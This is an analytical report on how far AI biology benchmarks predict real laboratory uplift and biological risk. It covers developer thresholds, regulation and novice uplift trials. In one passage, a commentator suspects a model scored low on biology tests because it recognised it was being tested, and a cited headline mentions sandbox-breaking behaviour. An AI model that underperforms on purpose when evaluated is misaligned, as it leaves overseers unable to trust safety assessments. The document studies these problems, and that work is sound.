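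Even that figure does not measure the share of protocols that would work in a laboratory, because rubric points are added up, while the steps of an experiment depend on each other. LifeSciBench's sample task, about choosing a treatment from tumour data, awards ten points for identifying the tumour regions and three for acknowledging that a common type of drug might not work well. An answer can pass without those three points, but a protocol with one serious omission may produce nothing. In a hypothetical ten-step protocol, if a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

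The score can also understate a model's usefulness. An answer that scores below 70% might still contain the one correction a user needed. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. A user can also ask the model to explain or try again, which the test didn't allow.

The figure also doesn't measure uplift. GPT-Rosalind scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.5, but that doesn't mean a scientist's success rate would rise by ten points if they switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind.

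### Predictive validity

A university can check the predictive validity of its entrance exam by tracking whether admitted students with higher marks later do better. To check an AI benchmark this way, researchers would need to have people work with each of several models with different scores and record how well the resulting experiments go. The papers on LABBench2, LifeSciBench and Benchling's protocol test don't report such a comparison.

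In the review of LifeSciBench, 98.3% of the experts' responses agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work in the life sciences. This is a good reason to prefer LifeSciBench to a quiz, but it is not evidence of predictive validity. Every teacher in a university might find an entrance exam sensible even if its marks predicted very little about students' later performance.

Liu and colleagues write that LifeSciBench does not directly measure what AI does in working laboratories, and they would like someone to correlate its scores with studies of models in real use. Sivakumar and colleagues say their benchmark does not directly measure laboratory results either, and that scientists normally go back and forth with a model instead of accepting its first answer. Laurent and colleagues list what LABBench2 leaves out, including physical work, unclear goals, and projects that change direction over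 days or weeks.

Establishing the link will be difficult because trials with people are expensive. Researchers can usually test only a few models, and a benchmark can match the trial's ranking of a few models by chance. If a trial ranked three models by how much they helped, a benchmark unrelated to laboratory work would still put them in the same order one time in six. The benchmark scores are also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's 30.6% on BenchBench-Cloning has a 95% confidence interval from 23.2% to 38.3%, which overlaps with those of the next three models.

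The ranking of the models can also depend on how many attempts they get. On the cloning plans, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6.1 Sol when each had one attempt, but Sol solved more of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 72% with ten. Extra attempts help a person only if they can recognise the one that works. An experienced biologist might be able to, but a novice would have to test the plans in a laboratory or guess. The same benchmark score could therefore correspond to good results for experts and poor ones for beginners.

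Any link that researchers find between benchmark scores and practical help in the laboratory may also weaken over time. Singhal wants developers to train models on tasks made from real experiments, much as they have trained them on coding problems. Scores and practical help should rise together if this training teaches general laboratory judgement. But if it mainly teaches models to write answers that score well on a rubric, scores will rise faster than practical help, and estimates based on older studies will overstate how much newer models help.

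### From a score to an estimate of risk

Even if researchers showed that a benchmark predicts laboratory success, they would still not have an estimate of risk. That gap is the main theme of Turner's preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, posted in late August 2026. Turner began it as an introduction for new members of his laboratory, and it grew into a review of hundreds of papers. He asks what biosecurity evaluations of AI models measure, how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains to connect them. He also draws on research about trials with people, DNA order screening, unlearning and developers' safety policies.

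That wider literature matters because much of the risk depends on factors other than the model. An estimate of the risk would have to account for how likely someone is to attempt harm, how much the model adds to what that person could already do, whether the laboratory work would succeed, and whether anyone would intervene. A benchmark helps estimate only what the model adds, and only indirectly. If companies that sell DNA got better at spotting suspicious orders, the risk would fall without changing any model's score.

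Evaluators often want to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and SecureBio's experts examined a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. This is a sensible way to test for the worst case, but the public uses a version with safeguards. A score from such a test could therefore accurately measure the model's ability and still overstate the present danger.

Benchmarks still have some use for judging risk, because a model that is much better at biology probably increases the risk, all else being equal. Deciding which score should cause alarm is much harder.

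Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights several unfamiliar tests of OpenAI's newest models. They come from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. In one test, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public, so it could not have read the results during training. In another, the company Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out a simulated genetic-engineering project on harmless organisms. The model had to design the work, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance, over what would be several weeks in a real laboratory. This simulation is much closer to laboratory practice than a multiple-choice question, but OpenAI states that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on it.

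## Which safety decisions rest on benchmark scores?

Turner's statement that companies, governments and funders base decisions about biological risk largely on test scores is partly true of the companies. They use benchmark scores to help decide when a model needs extra safeguards against helping people with little training. Anthropic relies more on expert opinion when it judges whether a model could substitute for a top specialist. The main laws on frontier AI require developers to assess the risk but do not name a benchmark, and there is little public evidence about how funders decide.

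### From a threshold to a safeguard

The large developers use written frameworks to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, to help it identify new capabilities and plan its response. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each framework defines capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. The company tests a new model and judges whether it has reached a threshold. If the model has, or if the company cannot tell, the company applies the matching safeguards.

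Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, defined in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its framework, High covers meaningful help to novices with known threats, and Critical includes help to experts with new ones.

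These definitions do not include a score, so the company has to decide which test results are warning signs. For CB-1, Anthropic considers a result notable if a model scores above 0.80 on two long virology planning tasks, or at least the experts' average of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning tasks, which Signature Science helped develop, and 0.58 on the VCT. Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that the model may have crossed CB-1, and treats it as if it had.

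The VCT mark no longer separates leading models from one another, since OpenAI's o3 scored nearly twice the experts' average in early 2025. Small differences above the mark also mean little. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's version of the test, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 after Anthropic updated that version. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful.

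Crossing a threshold can affect biologists' access to a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has filters that block most biology research tasks. Blocked biology requests go to the older Opus 5 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the protection is equally robust. Biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI applies its biological threshold to cheaper models too. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in that family as High, including the smallest.

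### Ruling out risk

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these protections, but it applied them because it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reasoned similarly, according to Turner's *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026). All three companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

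When models scored well below experts on biology benchmarks, companies could quickly rule out danger, although a test can leave out the skill that matters. Once models passed the experts, companies had to find better evidence or take precautions without it, because a score above the expert level does not show that a model is dangerous.

A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. Models often refuse questions that look dangerous, and each refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version without the usual safety training. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the sensitive tasks.

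A model might also do worse because it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), suspects that this happened with OpenAI's newest flagship. OpenAI's own tests showed very little improvement in biology over the previous model, while the outside company Sequitur Research found large improvements. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The suspicion is hard to confirm because the two sets of tests measured different skills, which could alone explain the different results. If Mowshowitz is right, a low score would give a company little assurance that its model is safe.

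The METR essay on the Active Site trial proposes a way to keep benchmarks useful. A company usually has between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release, which is far too short for a rigorous trial. Under the proposal, companies would continue to run benchmarks at each release, while a separate series of randomised trials, perhaps two a year at first, would check what the scores mean in practice. One trial could cover several models, because most of the cost is fixed once the researchers have recruited the participants. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them.

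The author accepts that some risk would remain between trials. If a trial showed that a model already in use helped novices more than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. A few months of higher risk might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely. This approach would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back. Companies would also have to build safeguards before a trial showed the need, since good filters probably take months to develop.

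The proposal seems sensible, though two trials a year would produce only a few results to compare with benchmark scores. The UVA study could be one such check, but the team has not announced a series of studies.

### The evidence in the newest system cards

Both companies released new flagship models in November 2026. Their evidence on biological risk comes from benchmarks, exercises with teams of experts, and red-teaming, in which people test how much dangerous help they can get from a model. The table includes the September card for Mythos 5.1, which shows how Anthropic weighs these kinds of evidence.

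| Evidence | GPT-6.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Tests by OpenAI and SecureBio, with mixed results | Modest improvement | VCT, virology planning, and sequence design and prediction |
| Expert red-teaming and exercises | Two leading pandemic scientists | Teams with 16 hours for each task | Specialists, non-specialists and a five-team exercise |
| Uplift trials with a control group | None described | None described | No separate result |
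| Laboratory work | Simulation only | None described | None |
| Source | Turner; Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz | Anthropic |

Turner and Mowshowitz both focus on what is new in the November cards, so they might not mention a trial that repeated an earlier method.

In EUREKA-Bench, one of OpenAI's new benchmarks, a model develops prediction methods for computational biology. Graders score each method's accuracy and originality separately, because OpenAI worries that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. On the company's established tests, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor at the High level and made small gains at the Critical level. OpenAI kept both GPT-6.2 models at High for biology. It has also begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical, by working out four scenarios for a more detailed analysis of the threats.

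The two pandemic scientists used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI has understandably not published the details, because they could be dangerous, but this means outsiders cannot check the scientists' judgement.

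For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of participants work with the model for 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In the exercise's two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders' estimates and participants' opinions look like uplift, but they cannot replace a comparison with people who tried the task without AI.

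Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case against Turner's statement. In one automated test, the model had to work out what made a set of biological sequences perform well and then design better ones. Anthropic judged that it matched the best of the 57 people who had taken the test, all drawn from the top of the US job market for this kind of work. The model also passed Anthropic's mark for notable capability on a second test aimed at CB-2. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold.

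Anthropic's reasons came mostly from people who had worked with the model. They found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas and tended to build on a user's poor plan without challenging it. It also presented guesses as firm figures and sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision about models of this class, and in this case it gave the expert evidence more weight than the scores.

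Expert opinion also has problems. Three chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a catastrophic scenario, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With so few experts, the result can depend heavily on who takes part. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

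The five-team exercise on a hypothetical crop disease was less reassuring. All the teams used the model, but only two included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, yet the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group, its partner in the exercise, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. The specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

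Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but reasonably asks what result would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion. If a benchmark has a published passing mark, outsiders can at least see when a model has crossed it. A company that weighs scores, ratings and experts' comments together can consider more evidence, but its decision is harder to predict or check.

Anthropic has also found the decision harder over time. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, it called its finding that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it restricted access to sensitive biology research without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. It later did the same for Mythos 5.1, and it applied the expanded safeguards to Opus 5.5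 as well, according to that model's September *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also updated the threshold itself, a change listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

Turner's statement is more accurate for less advanced releases. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it expects the results would not change its assessment. It ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) came out in April. To decide which models need trials, the company presumably relies on evidence that is easier to gather, including benchmarks. Scores may therefore matter most in deciding whether anyone gathers stronger evidence.

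### Governments and funders

Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute has also measured models' biological ability directly, and found in 2025 that they had surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has hired Signature Science to develop new chemical and biological benchmarks. The hiring shows that the US government wants such scores, but not how much its decisions depend on them.

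The US government has also influenced a release directly. Before the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed officials what the models could do. At the government's request, the company first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It is unclear whether biology scores contributed to the request, since the models were also highly capable in cybersecurity.

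California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. These risks include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, but developers choose how to test for this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and, like SB 53, does not name a benchmark.

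The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act mentions benchmarks as one way to decide which models belong in this class, but doesn't name a particular test or set a passing score. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that doesn't specifically measure biological ability.

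Benchmark scores therefore matter in law mainly through the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are in both that framework and the company's voluntary policy. A misleading benchmark score can affect both the company's safety decision and the assessment it publishes under the law.

The case for Turner's statement is weakest for funders. They have paid for both benchmarks and trials, but a grant to build a test does not show that its scores guide later grants. There is some indirect evidence that scores affect how people in the field judge the risk. The METR author reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat when the Active Site result fell short of what the scores had suggested. Some of them may have been funders, but it is not known whether the result changed what they funded.

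### The guidance the UVA team has promised

The UVA team has described its promised guidance only in general terms, and the substance will have to wait for the results.

For developers, the results will probably be most relevant to thresholds like CB-1. Anthropic's example of basic technical training is an undergraduate science degree, which is close to the UVA students' background. The company already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so evidence that the models give people with this training little practical help could support looser restrictions on ordinary biology, while evidence of substantial help would support the current caution. The study can help much less with decisions about CB-2, because students' work on standard experiments will not show whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist.

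SB 53 and the AI Act require developers to assess their models but don't specify which biology tests are trustworthy. If the UVA team shows that some benchmarks predict laboratory results better than others, regulators will have a firmer basis for questioning a company's choice of tests.

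## What have earlier trials with novices found?

Uplift trials differ in how much biology the participants know and in whether they work at a computer or in a wet lab. By mid-2026 researchers had published roughly a dozen, in which only novices worked in a wet lab and people with more training did only written work. People with some biology training are the closest match to the UVA students, and no trial published since then seems to have put them in a wet lab.

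In January 2024, OpenAI published a written trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Graders marked the answers out of 10. Access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND exercise from the same period, with 36 participants of mixed experience, also found no significant difference. Newer models appear to help experts more. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates using the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those who had only the internet.

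If people who know more biology gain more from a model, trials with novices will understate the uplift among the UVA students. The evidence that they gain more is thin, since it comes mainly from a non-significant difference with a model that is now very old. Trials with experts could provide better evidence, but METR (2026) expects them to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than with an established protocol. The UVA team avoids much of this difficulty by recruiting students and using harmless organisms.

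### Novices at a computer

Novices gain a lot from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked novices to solve problems from eight benchmarks, some with AI models and others with only the web. The novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for a long planning exercise. When using AI, participants could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

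After adjusting for variation in the data, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They also write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but the ratio of those percentages is only about 3.4. The figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, because the paper labels its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval and an odds ratio of that size is consistent with the two percentages.

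Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A novice who gets 5% of questions right has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, the novices with AI would have got nearly 21% right.

The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates are close when success is rare and move apart as it becomes common. If novices could already answer half the questions, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise their accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high, and even a perfect score would only double it. Multiplying the success rate by four would therefore overstate the effect on easier tasks. If novices without AI score 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with AI.

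The gains varied considerably between benchmarks. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the web and 27.7% with AI. On a similar test about practical work with human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The largest difference was on one ABC-Bench coding task, where the average score was 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it.

Long-Form Virology, a planning exercise in several stages, was the only benchmark on which participants with AI did not score higher. They averaged 0.53, against 0.58 for those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Everyone in this exercise had received the main published paper on the subject, so the control group did not have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this is why AI gave no advantage. They may be right, but the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some of the models refused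 to answer.

If they are right that AI helps mainly by finding the right source, it will help less in the UVA study wherever a web search finds that source just as easily. Protocols for standard experiments on harmless organisms are often easy to find online. The UVA control group may therefore do better than the novices did on these benchmarks, which would make the measured uplift smaller.

### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

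Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts without AI, and novices with AI outperformed those experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the human pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% compared with the novices' 25.3%.

These comparisons somewhat favor the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. A novice with AI and plenty of time can apparently match a hurried expert on difficult questions, but nobody has shown that the novice would outperform the expert if both had the same time.

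The models often did better alone than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the score of the novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices must often have failed to get a right answer that the model could give, or got it and chose another. About 83% of them tried to check what the models told them, but participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

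Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge from many fields, is an exception. The novices with AI got 27.8% of the questions right, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This is weak evidence that novices can improve on a model's answers, because the study used only 18 of the exam's questions and a few participants had found questions from the exam online.

These results bear directly on Turner's question because a model's own score was an unreliable guide to what novices could do with it, even when both answered the same questions and no laboratory work was involved. Much the same novices, using much the same models, reached about half of the best model's score on one test and 70% on another. The link between a benchmark and a laboratory result is unlikely to be stronger unless the users are better at getting help from a model, as the UVA students may be.

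The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely confident in an answer, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without AI about 35%. A student who is equally overconfident about a protocol may hand it in with a serious mistake.

The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered all the questions on six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. But the alternation was fixed rather than random, and the sample was small. Another 47 people, with scientific and programming backgrounds, did the coding and planning tasks, each either with AI or without it. Some participants had tested language models before and may have used them better than most novices would. These flaws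 seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 5% and 17%, but they make its exact size less certain.

### The Active Site trial

AI made much less difference when novices had to do the laboratory work themselves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the Active Site trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were more like the UVA students than one might expect of "novices".

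The participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells (cell culture), assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to the AI group or the control group. The AI group could use the web and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Only four of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI for help with the study, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. The trial therefore seems to have largely avoided the problem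 of control groups secretly using chatbots.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which would suggest that AI reduced the chance of success by about a fifth. But if one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.99. With two more successes it would have been 1.18, and people might have read the trial as weak evidence that AI helps.

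The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

Although 153 people worked for eight weeks, the trial's estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and the precision of such a ratio depends mostly on that number. A standard approximation for the uncertainty of the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is the square root of 1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76, which is about 0.65. Nearly all of this comes from the terms for the four and five successes. Converted back, the margin is a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, which gives an interval close to the published one. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.53 to 1.18.

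The trial had so few successes that its non-significant result is weak evidence that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

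### Individual tasks and intermediate steps

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for all five tasks.

| Task | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
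| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% against 55.3% and a P value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, an advantage at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The test was also one-sided, meaning it could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have given a P value closer to 0.1.

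Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Similar numbers had dropped out or missed too many sessions in each group, 13 with AI and 12 without, so excluding them probably did not distort the comparison much. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so a single significant result could be due to chance. But people with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with this task.

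Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. The model uses tasks with many successes to improve the estimates for those with few. The estimated success rate with AI on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times the rate with the web alone. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% probability that AI gives some benefit.

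The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. It estimates a benefit because the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and completing all three requires succeeding at each. This is a reasonable use of the data, but it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. The AI group did slightly worse at DNA assembly, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

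People with AI also tended to get further in tasks that they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently. In both versions, the exception is the last step of DNA assembly.

The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. A person who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a few more people getting started could raise the AI group's figures at several steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps is a better guide. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Some of these people might have finished with more time, but the trial can't show how many.

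Hong and colleagues did not detect any effect of prior biology experience on how much AI helped with cell culture, the only task with enough successes to test this. Most participants scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of their biology experience, so there were few experienced people to compare with the rest. We can therefore infer little from this result about the UVA students.

The 1.42 from this trial and the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues are not directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of success rates and the second is an odds ratio. Expressed as a ratio of success rates, the Zhang result is about 3.5. That is still much larger than 1.4, but the trials used different people and tasks. Each participant in the laboratory also needed a long series of things to go right, whereas a benchmark question is finished once it is answered.

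### The Los Alamos pilot

Before the Active Site trial, the published studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one of these, a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab tried a common three-day experiment with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

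Three of the five people with AI completed the experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Everyone who failed could try again, and eventually four people with AI and three without completed it. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three of the people with AI and two of those without.

All these differences favour AI, but they amount to one or two people. If AI had no effect, chance would still give the AI group a lead of four to three or better about half the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, so the figures do not measure what either group could have done unaided. The Los Alamos team says only that its results are consistent with uplift.

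The pilot is more useful as a guide to choosing a task. The team concluded that its experiment had been too easy, because most people without AI could complete it, which left little room for AI to make a difference. It recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group could finish. Active Site's core tasks met that requirement, but hardly anyone in the AI group could finish them either, which made the result hard to interpret.

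Active Site found differences easier to detect in single tasks and steps, where around half the participants succeeded. A moderately difficult task therefore seems a safer choice for a trial of moderate size, even if it resembles the feared scenario less closely. The UVA team will also have to decide how difficult its protocols should be. Having professionals carry them out should raise the success rate above what novices managed, perhaps by so much that the study runs into the same problem as the Los Alamos trial.

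### Forecasts of the result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result of the Active Site trial after it had begun but before anyone knew the outcome (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

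| Success at all three core tasks | Web only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Active Site was even more optimistic when it planned the trial, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The trial turned out to be too small because it was planned around those rates.

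The virologists were furthest from the actual rates, although they knew the work best. Their main mistake was to overestimate novices in general. Their predicted rise from 30% to 40% is an increase of a third, which is a smaller relative benefit than the other forecasters expected and close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks. This comparison is weak evidence, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. But it shows that a forecast can be wrong about how hard laboratory work is for beginners and roughly right about how much AI helps them. METR counts the control group's result among the trial's main contributions because experts had long disagreed about what novices could do without AI.

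The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, including an accidental one, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Other results would have changed the forecasts more. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate then rose to 0.7%. So if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the forecasters' estimate would roughly double. They thought laboratory ability mattered but expected other things to limit the danger too.

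### Laboratory evidence since the trial

The UK AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, cites internal studies in which "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to an AI model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The UK government put the finding more strongly in its announcement, saying that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach".

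The institute's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Active Site's. More than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture using only the web, though the trial's planners had expected the task to be difficult for people without a teacher. Success with a model is therefore not evidence of uplift by itself. The institute's studies are internal, so outsiders cannot examine them as closely as the Active Site trial, whose researchers published a detailed analysis.

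Repeating the Active Site trial with newer models would help more than further argument about the original. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts are cautious, and Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have tended to exceed forecasters' expectations. No such repeat seems to have been published by early December 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as yet to come, and they expected that such trials could find greater uplift.

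## Why did high benchmark scores not turn into laboratory success?

Whether newer models would help novices more than the 2025 models did depends on why the 2025 models helped so little. The Active Site trial used capable models, which Hong and colleagues chose partly for their scores on tests of protocols, virology and cloning. Refusals were probably not the main obstacle, because the models ran without the filters that developers add to block dangerous biology requests.

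Researchers have pointed to the novices' lack of hands-on skill, their poor use of the models, wrong advice from the models, and benchmark questions that no beginner would write. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for predicting laboratory results from a benchmark score.

### Hands-on skill

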